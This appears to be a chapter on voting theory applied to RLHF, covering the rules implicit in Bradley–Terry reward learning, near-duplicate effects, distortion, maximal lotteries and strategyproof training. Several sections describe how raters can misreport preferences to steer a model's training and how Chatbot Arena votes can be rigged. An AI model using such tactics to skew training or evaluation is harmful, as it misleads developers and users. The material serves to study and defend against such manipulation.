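Members of a small panel have more reason to study strategy than citizens in a large election, and they may know one another's views and vote together repeatedly. The plurality experiment suggests that such people learn quickly when the best strategy is simple. By the fourth election, participants cast fewer than half their votes for the candidate nearest to their own position, even though they could not talk to each other.

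RCV was harder to exploit in the laboratory mainly because participants had to work out the count in their heads. Two of Dellis and Kröger's participants found a best ballot in every set on the first attempt under both rules, but they took an average of 170 seconds per ballot under RCV and 81 seconds under Borda. A panel member who knows the other ballots could use a computer to work out the count.

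A panel therefore shouldn't rely on RCV's complexity to deter strategic voting. Uncertainty about the other ballots is better protection, since Eggers and Nowacki found that opportunities for strategic voting under RCV tend to disappear when voters can't predict the result precisely. A panel can preserve some of that uncertainty by keeping ballots secret until everyone has voted, but secrecy won't stop members who agree on a plan beforehand.

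## The voting rule inside AI training from human comparisons

A panel that votes on how an AI system should behave must first choose a voting rule. Developers who use RLHF rarely choose one deliberately, because the formula that turns raters' comparisons into a reward model already contains a rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes such formulas as implicit aggregation rules. Under ideal conditions, the standard formula ranks responses by the Borda count.

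### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model behind the formula in 1952, and Ernst Zermelo had used the same idea in 1929 to rate players in tournaments. It gives each response *y* a reward r(*y*) and assumes that a rater prefers *y* to *z* with probability

e^r(*y*) / (e^r(*y*) + e^r(*z*)).

The probability that the rater picks *y* depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either option. If *y*'s reward is higher by 1, the rater picks *y* 73 percent of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95 percent of the time.

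Developers look for the rewards that make the raters' choices most probable. For each comparison, they compute the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The sum over all comparisons is the loss, which training makes as small as possible. When the reward for *y* is 1 higher than the reward for *z*, a rater who picks *y* adds 0.31 to the loss and a rater who picks *z* adds 1.31.

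The model treats all disagreement between raters as noise around one true set of rewards. If raters want different things, the fitted rewards are a compromise between their preferences, and the loss function determines which compromise.

### Why the learned reward follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the learned reward ranks the responses to a prompt by their Borda scores if unlimited numbers of raters compare every pair of responses, all pairs come up equally often, and the reward model can give each response any score. Lowell Anderson and colleagues had published a similar result in 2009, but about voting rather than AI training.

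P(*y*, *z*) is the share of raters who prefer *y* to *z*, and σ(*x*) is 1/(1 + e^−*x*). The model predicts that P(*y*, *z*) equals σ(r(*y*) − r(*z*)). The Borda score of *y* is the sum of P(*y*, *z*) over all the other responses *z*. Multiplying this score by the number of raters gives the usual Borda points.

**Step one: find how the loss changes with one reward.** The pair *y* and *z* contributes

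−P(*y*, *z*) log σ(r(*y*) − r(*z*)) − P(*z*, *y*) log σ(r(*z*) − r(*y*)).

The derivative of this with respect to r(*y*) is σ(r(*y*) − r(*z*)) − P(*y*, *z*), the predicted share minus the actual share.

Second, at the minimum of the training loss, the differences between the predicted and actual shares for *y* must sum to zero over every *z*. The predicted shares for *y* therefore add up to its Borda score, even if each prediction is wrong.

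**Step three is to compare responses.** Let f(*t*) be the sum of σ(*t* − r(*z*)) over all responses *z*. When *t* = r(*y*), the term for *y* is σ(0), or one half, so by step two f(r(*y*)) is the Borda score of *y* plus one half. The function f is the same for every response and always increases with *t*, so a response has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Developers often add a small penalty on large rewards. This adds another increasing term to f, so the conclusion still holds.

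In the nine ballots about a borderline request, warn has 11 Borda points, and comply and refuse have 8 each. If we set the rewards of comply and refuse to 0, the reward of warn is log(11/7), or about 0.45.

| Comparison | Raters who agree | Share the reward predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Warn over comply | 5 of 9 (56%) | 61% |
| Warn over refuse | 6 of 9 (67%) | 61% |
| Refuse over comply | 5 of 9 (56%) | 50% |

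The reward model's predictions for warn are right on average but wrong for each pair. It also gives comply and refuse the same score, although a majority prefers refuse.

In the next stage of RLHF, the developers train the AI system to earn a high reward without drifting too far from its original behavior. Ideal training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training favors high rewards, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the system originally gave each of the three responses a third of the time, after training it warns 44 percent of the time at β = 1 and 98 percent at β = 10. A large β can therefore make the system almost always give a response that has only a modest lead in Borda points.

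Halpern and colleagues note that Borda favors responses that most raters find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. This helps compromises like "warn", but critics say it rewards blandness. Borda also has known weaknesses, including an incentive for raters to misreport their preferences.

### Majority labels produce a different rule

According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers collect several opinions on each pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice, treating the minority as noise. This changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. Each response now has a recorded win rate of either 1 or 0 against every other, so its Borda score on the cleaned data equals that number.

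On the nine ballots, warn wins two contests, refuse one and comply none, so majority labels break the tie between comply and refuse. They can also change the winner. In the earlier profile, where two voters rank *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and a third ranks *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*, the raw comparisons give *b* the highest reward and the majority labels give it to *a*. Copeland always ranks a Condorcet winner first, whereas Borda may not. Replacing raw comparisons with majority labels looks like routine data cleaning, but it selects Copeland over Borda, a choice voting theorists have long disputed.

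### Near-duplicate responses

Adding a clumsier version of "comply" to the nine ballots made "comply" the Borda winner, but that example relied on every voter noticing that the copy was worse. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) that standard reward learning is unstable even if raters are indifferent between a copy and the original.

In their example, 64 percent of raters' choices favor *a* over *b*, 64 percent favor *b* over *c*, and 55 percent favor *c* over *a*. If we count a response's comparison with itself as one half, the Borda scores are 1.59 for *a*, 1.50 for *b* and 1.41 for *c*. Adding an exact copy of *c* changes the scores to 2.04 for *a*, 2.14 for *b* and 1.91 for each version of *c*. The copy makes every contest against *c* count twice, which helps *b* and hurts *a*. The highest reward therefore moves from *a* to *b*, even though the copy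 gave the developers no new information.

Procaccia and colleagues fix this by giving less weight to responses that have close neighbors. They represent each response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the weights of the two responses being compared.

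For example, responses at three corners of a square, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-copy of the third at (0.9, 1), the two versions have a combined weight of 0.42, and the weights of the other two responses fall to 0.34 and 0.24. In the example with *a*, *b* and *c*, the two copies of *c* would split its weight, and *a* would still rank first.

The paper proves that, with the weighted loss, adding a response close enough to an existing one changes no reward by more than any chosen tolerance, however small. The new response and the existing one also receive nearly equal rewards.

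The proof assumes that raters' opinions change smoothly from one point in the space to the next. How well the repair works therefore depends on how the developers measure similarity. If one answer recommends 5 milligrams of a drug and another recommends 50, their text may be nearly identical, and a crude measure would treat them as duplicates.

### How a reward model can overrule unanimous raters

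If every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher Borda score, so a reward model that could score each response independently would always score it higher. Real reward models can't score responses independently because they compute every score from one shared set of parameters, which lets them score responses that no rater has seen.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that sharing parameters can break the Pareto condition. They studied linear reward models, which compute a response's reward as a weighted sum of numbers, called features, that describe the response. For the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad class of similar losses, they constructed a case in which every rater prefers one response to another, but the trained model gives the second a higher reward.

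*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the problem with an example that has only one rater. In this version with specific numbers, each response has two features, and the rater values a response by adding half the first feature to the second. The reward model must learn two weights whose squares add up to 1.

| Response | Features | Value to the rater | Learned reward |
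|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| *b* | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *c* | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The rater prefers *c* to *b*, but the reward model ranks *b* higher. Weights in the rater's own proportions, 0.45 and 0.89, would rank all three responses correctly, with a loss of 1.68. Weights of about 1.00 and 0.06 have a loss of 1.34. They give much higher probability to the rater's two choices of *a*, which lowers the loss by more than misranking *b* and *c* raises it.

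The example depends on the limit on the weights. Without it, the model could scale up the rater's own weights until it predicted every choice with near certainty. When several raters disagree, their disagreement keeps the weights small without an explicit limit, because a large gap between the rewards for a pair that splits the raters predicts their choices poorly, whichever response it favors. In the case that Ge and colleagues constructed, two groups of raters disagree about every pair except one, which consists of two nearly identical responses.

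Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the problem persists for more flexible reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree, and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if their parameters are bounded. The problem can arise with only two features and three raters. They conjecture that it also persists for deeper networks.

These theorems prove that a reward model can overrule unanimous raters, but the examples use more responses as the model becomes more flexible. The construction for polynomials of degree *d* uses *d*(*d* + 1) + 2 responses, or 112 for degree 10. A modern reward model has far more capacity than such a polynomial, so the theorems give little reason to expect it to overrule unanimous raters often. Such a failure is most plausible when two responses differ only slightly, in a way that few other comparisons involve.

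Switching to majority labels doesn't solve the problem, because Ge and colleagues show that every linear rule that uses only majority preferences violates the Pareto condition in some case. They propose a modified Copeland rule that chooses only among rankings that respect unanimous preferences. It also returns the majority's ranking whenever majority preferences are consistent and a linear reward can express them.

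Hollender and Kraiczy propose keeping the usual training but changing the data. They prove that a linear reward model respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly and the two responses are the same distance apart in every pair. Developers can equalize the distances by rescaling, but covering every direction evenly may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

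They also suggest treating the principles in a constitution as the voters. Hundreds of raters will seldom all agree, but three principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness often will. Giving the higher reward to a response that is worse by every principle would then violate the Pareto condition.

### Comparisons hide how much people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If 80 percent of users gain 1 from leaving the information out and the other 20 percent gain 20 from including it, the average gain across all users is 0.8 from leaving it out and 4 from including it. But 80 percent of the comparisons favor leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

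No formula can always correct for this, because very different populations can produce the same comparisons. Procaccia and colleagues describe two populations that each choose *a* over *b* a third of the time. In the first, every rater values *b* more by 0.69. In the second, half the raters value *b* more by a large amount, say 6.9, and the other half value *a* more by 0.69. On average, *b* leads by 0.69 in the first population and 3.1 in the second, but we could not distinguish the two populations even with unlimited comparisons.

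Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much this ignorance can reduce people's average reward. They scale each rater's rewards to lie between 0 and 1. They define the *distortion* of a method as the highest average reward that any policy could achieve divided by the average reward that the method's policy achieves, for the least favorable population that could have produced the comparisons. A distortion of 5 means that people may get only a fifth of the average reward that was possible.

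The results depend on a number η (eta), which measures how consistently raters choose the response they value more. A rater who values *y* more than *z* by some gap picks *y* with probability σ(η × gap).

| η | Rater picks the better response when the gap is 0.1 | When the gap is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% |
| 10 | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

More consistent raters make the problem worse. When η is 1, raters make more mistakes on close calls than on clear ones, so their error rate gives some information about how strong their preferences are. When η is 100, they rarely make mistakes even on close calls, so slight and strong preferences produce nearly the same data.

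Suppose η is 10. One rater in ten values *a* at 1 and *b* at 0, and the other nine value *a* at 0 and *b* at 0.023. The first group nearly always picks *a*, while the second group picks *b* 56 percent of the time. *b* therefore wins just over half of all comparisons, and a rule that follows the majority chooses *b*. But the average reward is 0.10 for *a* and 0.021 for *b*, a ratio of almost η/2.

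A coin flip between the two responses would do better in this case, but Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion lower than about η/2 if each rater makes one comparison. Halpern and colleagues report that if training always picks the response with the highest Borda score, the worst-case distortion is at least about η and at most a constant times η². These bounds describe large values of η. Because they are worst cases, they don't predict how much welfare an actual system loses.

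Asking each rater for slightly more information would help. If each rater makes only one comparison, a population in which everyone is indifferent looks the same as one split evenly between two passionate camps. Two comparisons from each rater can distinguish these populations, because passionate raters give the same answer twice. Halpern and colleagues cite several papers in which two comparisons per rater, or a choice of the best of three responses, are enough to identify the mix of preferences almost completely under suitable assumptions. Response times may also help, since people tend to decide faster when they care more.

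### Keeping the cycle: maximal lotteries

A reward model also has to put all the responses in order, even when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose 20 raters rank the three ways of handling a borderline request as follows:

- eight rank comply, warn, refuse;
- seven rank warn, refuse, comply;
- five rank refuse, comply, warn.

Of the 20 raters, 13 prefer comply to warn, 15 prefer warn to refuse, and 12 prefer refuse to comply. The Borda count gives warn 22 points, comply 21 and refuse 17, so standard training would favor warn, although most raters prefer comply to warn.

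A *maximal lottery* chooses at random instead, with probabilities that no alternative can beat on average. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea and Peter Fishburn developed it. We can define it through a game in which two players each pick a response without seeing the other's choice. The raters then vote between the two responses, and the winning player scores the margin of victory:

| | Against comply | Against warn | Against refuse |
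|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0 | +6 | −4 |
| Warn | −6 | 0 | +10 |
| Refuse | +4 | −10 | 0 |

Any fixed choice loses to one of the others, so a player who wants to be safe has to randomize. Let *c*, *w* and *r* be the probabilities of comply, warn and refuse. Since each player can copy the other's strategy, neither can guarantee an average score above 0. To guarantee at least 0, the probabilities must satisfy:

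- against comply, 4*r* − 6*w* ≥ 0;
- against warn, 6*c* − 10*r* ≥ 0;
- against refuse, 10*w* − 4*c* ≥ 0.

If all three are equalities, *r* is 1.5 times *w* and *c* is 2.5 times *w*. The probabilities must add to 1, so comply gets 50 percent, warn 20 percent and refuse 30 percent. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Warn, the Borda winner, gets the smallest share because its only loss is to the response the lottery picks most often.

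If there is a strict Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. On the original nine ballots, that means warn every time.

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same game to a whole AI system. Developers train a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer. They then train the AI system against versions of itself, making its responses more likely to win these predicted comparisons, without converting the predictions into a reward for each response. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. With one prompt, a fixed list of responses and no penalty for drifting from the original system, that policy is the maximal lottery.

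Gölz and colleagues prove that this method has a distortion of at most about η/2, the best that any method can guarantee. The result still holds when training includes a drift penalty, if we compare the policy only with others that have drifted no further. In that setting, RLHF's guarantee is exponentially worse, and RLHF has no finite guarantee if developers don't draw the pairs for comparison independently from the same source. It is still unknown how badly RLHF can do when the pairs come from the original system's own responses.

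Exact copies don't affect maximal lotteries, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can, however close they are. Suppose we add a reworded version of warn that does exactly as well as the original against comply and refuse, and that 11 of the 20 raters prefer to the original. The new version never does worse than the original in the game and sometimes does better, so it gets the whole 20 percent and the original gets zero. The system still warns 20 percent of the time, so little has changed if the two wordings mean the same thing. If they differ in a way that matters to a minority, a majority of one or two raters has fully decided which version the system uses.

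Randomizing also works poorly for requests that might be dangerous, because a user who gets a refusal can ask again. A system that complies half the time has a 94 percent chance of complying at least once in four attempts. Randomizing is a better fit for questions of taste or opinion, where variety does no harm.

### Evidence from trained reward models

The Borda theorem assumes many comparisons of every pair. In practice, developers often generate new responses for each comparison, so a response may appear only once. The reward model then has to infer that response's score from other responses, and we can no longer use the theorem to predict exactly how the model will rank them.

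Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem in a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Every rater values an option below 0.8 at its own number. Half the raters value an option from 0.8 up at twice its number, and the rest value it at zero. The average value still equals the option's number, so it rises steadily along the whole scale, but at 0.8, where opinions split, the Borda score drops from about 0.9 to 0.45. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda score.

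They also trained reward models based on language models, using a public dataset from Anthropic. In half of its comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful and honest response, and in the other half, the more harmless one. The combined data didn't include which standard each rater had used. They then scored pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick an AI system into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

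| Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with raters about which response is more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Combining the two standards produced a reward model that scored the harmful response higher a quarter of the time. This is good evidence that one score can hide a conflict between objectives. It is weaker evidence for Borda, since many ways of combining the two sets of judgments would give a result in between. The experiment tested only the reward models, not an AI system trained on them.

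The same paper tests a remedy: a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed or used different standards. When the researchers judged each response by the bottom end of its range, one version of the model preferred the harmful response only 13.4 percent of the time, with a helpfulness accuracy of 66.2 percent. When they used the average score instead, the same version preferred the harmful response 32.1 percent of the time, so the gain came from penalizing responses that might be bad by some standard.

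Procaccia and colleagues tested the effect of near-duplicates using the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote descriptions focused on food, art or romance, and simulated three types of rater with different tastes. The researchers collected 1,000 comparisons, then built a second dataset of the same size that also included descriptions focused on restaurants, which are similar to those about food. Under the standard loss, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset, but art did in the second. The weighted loss gave about the same rewards on both datasets.

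That experiment confirms that the problem can occur with real text and a small neural network, but the researchers chose the topics and the raters' tastes to produce it. They say the experiment doesn't show how common near-duplicates are in practice, and that ordinary answers to the same prompt would probably not divide so neatly by topic.

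## Strategic feedback: when raters try to steer an AI

A single vote rarely changes a large election, so most citizens gain little by studying strategy. The people who compare responses for RLHF can have more influence, partly because there are fewer of them. Alaska's August 2022 special election had 188,582 ballots. Community Alignment, a public dataset of people's choices between language-model responses, has more than 200,000 comparisons from about 3,000 people (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*). That is more than 60 comparisons each on average, so someone who wants to push a model in one direction gets many chances. A reward model trained on such comparisons also applies what it learns to responses nobody has rated.

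Raters can also make a mild preference look strong by always giving the same answer. A ranked ballot shows only the order of someone's preferences, but in the Bradley–Terry model, more consistent answers count as a stronger preference.

Many hired raters may not care how the finished system behaves, and those who do have to guess the others' answers. But a developer who wants the system to reflect people's values will look for raters who care.

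### How one rater can change the result

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study *k* raters who each want the finished system to suit them. Each rater has a private weight for each feature of a response, and values the response by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results.

Each rater compares a fixed set of pairs. An honest rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with their true weights, and a strategic rater answers as if they had different weights. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can expect to gain by answering strategically, whatever the others report. The developer wants the system that gives raters the highest average value.

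In the paper's simplest example, the first rater cares only about the first feature and the second rater only about the second:

| Response | Features | Value to first rater | Value to second rater | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| *b* | 0.75, 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, a method that picks the response with the highest total will choose *a*. But suppose the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first. Response *a* now seems to be worth nothing to that rater, so the totals become 0.50 for *a* and 0.75 for *b*. The method picks *b*, and the first rater gets 0.75 instead of 0.50.

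The same lie can also work against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximizes the value to the worst-off rater. Suppose the second rater gives each feature a weight of one half. Then *a* is worth 0.50 to both raters, while *b* is worth 0.75 to the first and only 0.375 to the second, so the method picks *a*. After the lie, *a* appears to be worth nothing to the first rater, and the method switches to *b*.

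One liar can also do far more damage than this. Suppose nine of ten raters care only about the first of three features and the tenth cares only about the second, each with a weight of 1.

| Response | Features | True total | Total if the tenth rater lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.99, 0, 0 | 8.91 | 8.91 |
| *b* | 0, 0.10, 0.995 | 0.10 | 8.96 |

The tenth rater gets nothing from *a*, so they claim to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 9. The method then picks *b*. The liar gains 0.10, and the other nine raters lose everything. (The numbers are an illustration, but the construction is the paper's, and it can bring the true total as close to zero as one likes.)

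This lie works because the tenth rater can claim a preference nine times as strong as anyone else's. The developer could prevent that by scaling every rater's weights to the same overall size. But scaling would not stop the lie in the two-rater example, where *b* would still beat *a* by 0.53 to 0.50.

### The price of a guarantee

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof training method achieves at most about 1/*k* of the best possible total, where *k* is the number of raters. They turn the training method into a voting rule and then apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof rule that can elect three or more options is a dictatorship.

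Suppose a single prompt has several possible responses, and each response has its own feature, so that a rater's weights are the values the rater gives the responses. We convert each voter's ranking into weights by giving the first choice a weight of 1, the second choice slightly less than 1, and the others weights close to 0 in descending order. We then run the training method on these weights, and the response it chooses is the winner.

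If raters can't gain by misreporting their weights, voters can't gain by misreporting their rankings. So either this voting rule has a dictator or it can elect at most two options, and both cases can go badly:

- Suppose the dictator ranks *a* first and *b* second, while everyone else ranks *b* first and *a* last. The rule elects *a*, which is worth a total of 1. Electing *b* would have been worth almost *k*.
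- If only two options can ever win, suppose every voter ranks both of them near the bottom. The winner is worth almost nothing to anyone.

Using chance doesn't improve the worst case. By Gibbard's theorem on lotteries, a strategyproof rule must randomly draw either a rater, whose favorite wins, or a pair of options to choose between. Suppose each of *k* raters values a different favorite at 1, the same second choice at almost 1, and everything else at about 0. Drawing a rater gives a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice would give almost *k*. With enough options, a randomly drawn pair will rarely include that second choice.

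Kleine Buening and colleagues describe this as a fundamental trade-off between honest reports and good outcomes. The trade-off is less severe when there are only a few possible responses. Picking one of *m* responses at random is strategyproof and, if none has a negative value, achieves at least 1/*m* of the best total on average. With a hundred raters and three ways to handle a request, a developer could guarantee an average of at least a third of the best total, rather than a hundredth. The theorem also doesn't show how large the loss is for typical raters.

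### Taking the median of each feature

To avoid the worst case, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and use medians, which already protect honest voters when preferences are single-peaked. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from that rater's comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights.
3. Choose the system that does best under the least favorable medians that the margins of error allow.

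Suppose three raters give caution weights of 1, 2 and −2. The average is 0.33, so a method based on averages makes the system cautious. If the third rater exaggerates by reporting −5, the average drops to −0.67 and the system becomes incautious. The median is 1 in both cases.

The method assumes that the developer can adjust each feature independently. The best system then has as much as possible of each feature whose median weight is positive and as little as possible of each feature whose median weight is negative. In effect, raters decide by majority vote whether the system should have more or less of each feature, and a rater can't gain by voting dishonestly when there are only two options.

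Without this assumption, raters can manipulate the median too. Suppose the only choices are *a* and *b* from the two-rater example, and three raters have weights of (1, 0.4), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0). The median weights are 0.5 and 0.4, so *a* wins with a score of 0.45 to *b*'s 0.375. The first rater slightly prefers *b* and can make it win by reporting a weight of 0 for the second feature, which lowers that feature's median to 0. Real responses bundle features too, since a longer answer may be both more informative and harder to read.

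Even if the assumption holds, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the developer has to estimate weights from a limited number of noisy comparisons. The most a rater can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons per rater, so halving the possible gain takes four times as many comparisons. The maximum gain also depends on how well those comparisons cover the different ways the system might behave.

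Raters still have some incentive to exaggerate, because overstating a weight makes an estimation error less likely to reverse its sign. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that this kind of exaggeration is harmless, because the rater is still pushing in the direction they really favor.

Their bound on the loss in average value has two main parts, one proportional to √(*d*/*k*) and the other to *k*√(*d*/*n*). As the number of raters, *k*, grows, the first part shrinks and the second grows. If a developer doubles the number of raters, each rater must make four times as many comparisons (*n*) to keep the second part constant, which means eight times as many comparisons in total.

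The first part of the bound covers the difference between the median and the average. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the proof treats the two as converging in large groups. That is true if opinions are spread symmetrically, but not if a minority cares much more than the majority. In the earlier example about college advice, leaving out Pell Grant information wins under the median no matter how many raters there are, although including it is better on average. The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't count how strongly people feel, even when they are sincere.

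That version of the paper contains proofs but no experiments, so it doesn't show how well the method works with real raters or language models.

### Voting on one query at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues ask how to combine the weights people report, leaving aside the problem of estimating weights. They treat the system's work as a long series of queries, each a choice between two responses, and summarize its behavior in an *impact vector*. For each query, they subtract the second response's features from the first's and multiply the difference by p − ½, where p is the system's probability of choosing the first response. The impact vector is the average of these products over all queries.

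Suppose there are two equally common queries, and the features are detail and caution:

| Query | First response minus second (detail, caution) | Chance the system picks the first | Contribution (detail, caution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2, 0 | 100% | 1, 0 |
| Two | 2, −4 | 25% | −0.5, 1 |

The average of the two contributions is (0.25, 0.5), which is the impact vector. Multiplying each number by a person's weight for that feature and adding the results gives that person's welfare, relative to a system that chooses by flipping a coin. Someone who gives both features a weight of 1 gets 0.75. Someone with weights of 2 for detail and −1 for caution gets 0, so the system is no better for them than a coin flip. The two numbers in the impact vector are enough to work out how the system affects each person, however many parameters it has.

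In this setting, the developer can ask people to vote on each query separately. The developer can use any rule for turning the votes into a probability for each response, as long as extra votes for a response never make it less likely and a unanimous vote always prevails. For example, the system could follow the majority, or it could match the vote shares, choosing a response 70 percent of the time if 70 percent of people prefer it.

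Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that all such rules are strategyproof. A person's welfare is a sum with one term for each query, and their vote on a query affects only that query's term, so they do best by voting for the response they prefer on each query. They can't exaggerate, because a vote doesn't record how strong their preference is.

Matching the vote shares has the same average effect as random dictatorship, which means drawing one person for each query and doing what that person wants. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can have this same average effect on everyone, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer wouldn't need to hold a lottery.

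Majority voting on each query is strategyproof and has no dictator. This is consistent with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which assumes that voters may rank the possible outcomes in any order. Here, an outcome is the system's behavior on all queries together. With fixed weights, someone who prefers one response to a query prefers it whatever the system does on other queries. Two queries give four possible patterns of behavior, which can be ranked in 24 ways, but only 8 of those rankings satisfy this condition.

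The limit of two responses per query also matters, because the theorem applies again to any query where the system can comply, warn or refuse, unless somebody first narrows the choice to two.

Honest votes on separate queries can also lead to a result that everyone dislikes, as in the earlier vote on adding three principles to a constitution.

### When exaggeration pays in ordinary RLHF

The impact vector also helps explain what raters can gain under ordinary RLHF, where developers pool all comparisons without tracking who made them. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the rated queries are representative of those the system will receive, and that the system chooses each response as often as the fitted model predicts raters would. Under these assumptions, they prove that training has the same effect on everyone's welfare as drawing a rater for each query and copying that rater's answer.

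Suppose a rater values *y* 0.5 more than *z*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rater, if honest, picks *y* 62 percent of the time. If one such rater in a group of ten always picks *y* instead, *y*'s share of the group's answers rises by about 4 percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rater can always gain a little more by exaggerating their preferences further.

In ordinary language, though, a rater who always picks the response they prefer isn't lying. Once every rater does this, none can exaggerate any further, and pooled training becomes a strategyproof vote on each query. But the developer loses the information about strength of preference that inconsistent answers provide. Gölz and colleagues found the same problem in a different analysis, where worst-case losses grow as raters become more consistent.

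These results don't apply if the developer further trains the system to maximize reward, as RLHF usually does, because the system then no longer matches the raters' vote shares.

### The cost measured on real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues used four sets of real choices to estimate how much welfare would be lost under a strategyproof rule. They estimated each person's weights, calculated which system would give the highest total welfare, and compared it with a random dictatorship in which everyone has an equal chance of being drawn.

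| Dataset | People chose between | Average majority margin | Welfare lost under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Two patients | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | Two language-model responses | 60 points | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | Two recipients of donated food | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | Two groups in a trolley problem | 41 points | 41.8% |

A margin of 66 points corresponds to a split of 83 to 17. The last column shows how much the random dictatorship loses of the best possible improvement over coin flips. It loses least where people agree most, because the person drawn then usually wants what the majority wants.

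These losses are far from the worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can lose almost all the available welfare when a small group cares intensely about something that most people mildly oppose, as in the Pell Grant example. They didn't find that pattern in the four datasets. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which features were good and differed over how much each mattered.

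Random dictatorship also spread welfare more evenly than the other methods when people's choices were consistent. In the Community Alignment data, it still left some people worse off than coin flips would have, as did ordinary RLHF and the system with the highest total welfare. A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone, which lowers the total. But that method relies on how strongly people say they prefer each option, and nothing guarantees that they will report this honestly.

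Some of the estimates are more reliable than others. The fitted weights correctly predicted 87.8 percent of held-out choices in the kidney data but only 60.1 percent in the Moral Machine data, where guessing would get 50 percent. The largest loss in the table is therefore based on the least reliable preference estimates. The food data come from only 19 people, though all of them had a stake in the program.

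The calculations also assume that everyone's recorded choices are honest. They estimate what developers would give up by adopting a strategyproof rule, but not how much raters would lie without one. A developer needs both estimates to decide whether to adopt the rule.

### Paying for honest and careful ratings

Another approach is to change what raters earn. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments charge people for the effect of their reports on everyone else. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several proposals to adapt these payments to RLHF, but they consider payments impractical in many real applications. One difficulty is that a developer would have to charge raters for changing the result, which is odd when it hired them to give their opinions.

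They also describe a scheme that gives more weight over time to raters who prove accurate. This makes sense if the question has a right answer. If raters disagree because they hold different values, the developer has no neutral way to measure accuracy.

A separate problem is that raters who don't care about the system may answer without reading the responses. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, model raters who choose both how much effort to put in and whether to answer truthfully. They propose a mechanism called Acyclic Peer Agreement and set out three conditions it should meet, one of which is meant to stop raters from settling into answering without reading. They say they hope to prove that the mechanism meets all three, but they have not yet done so.

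Incentives for careful work may do little to stop deliberate steering. A small bonus can encourage raters to read two answers properly, but it won't deter someone who cares much more about how the system treats a political or moral question than about the bonus.

### Vote rigging on a public leaderboard

Public leaderboards offer some evidence about manipulation outside theoretical models. Chatbot Arena shows visitors responses from two anonymous language models and asks them to vote for the better response. It ranks the models by their Bradley–Terry scores. Developers have a reason to want a high rank, and anyone who supports a particular model can try to raise its rank.

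*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated vote rigging and measured how far it moved a chosen model up the ranking. Rigging was effective in simulations designed to resemble the real site. The paper presents these findings as a preliminary proof of concept. They show that the ranking is vulnerable, but they don't measure how often anyone has exploited it.

Studies of leaderboard manipulation are also only indirect evidence about RLHF. Visitors to a leaderboard choose to take part, and their votes rank models that already exist. A developer who hires raters can decide whom to recruit, track each person's answers and look for unusual patterns. But successful manipulation of training would change how the system behaves for everyone who uses it, not just its ranking.

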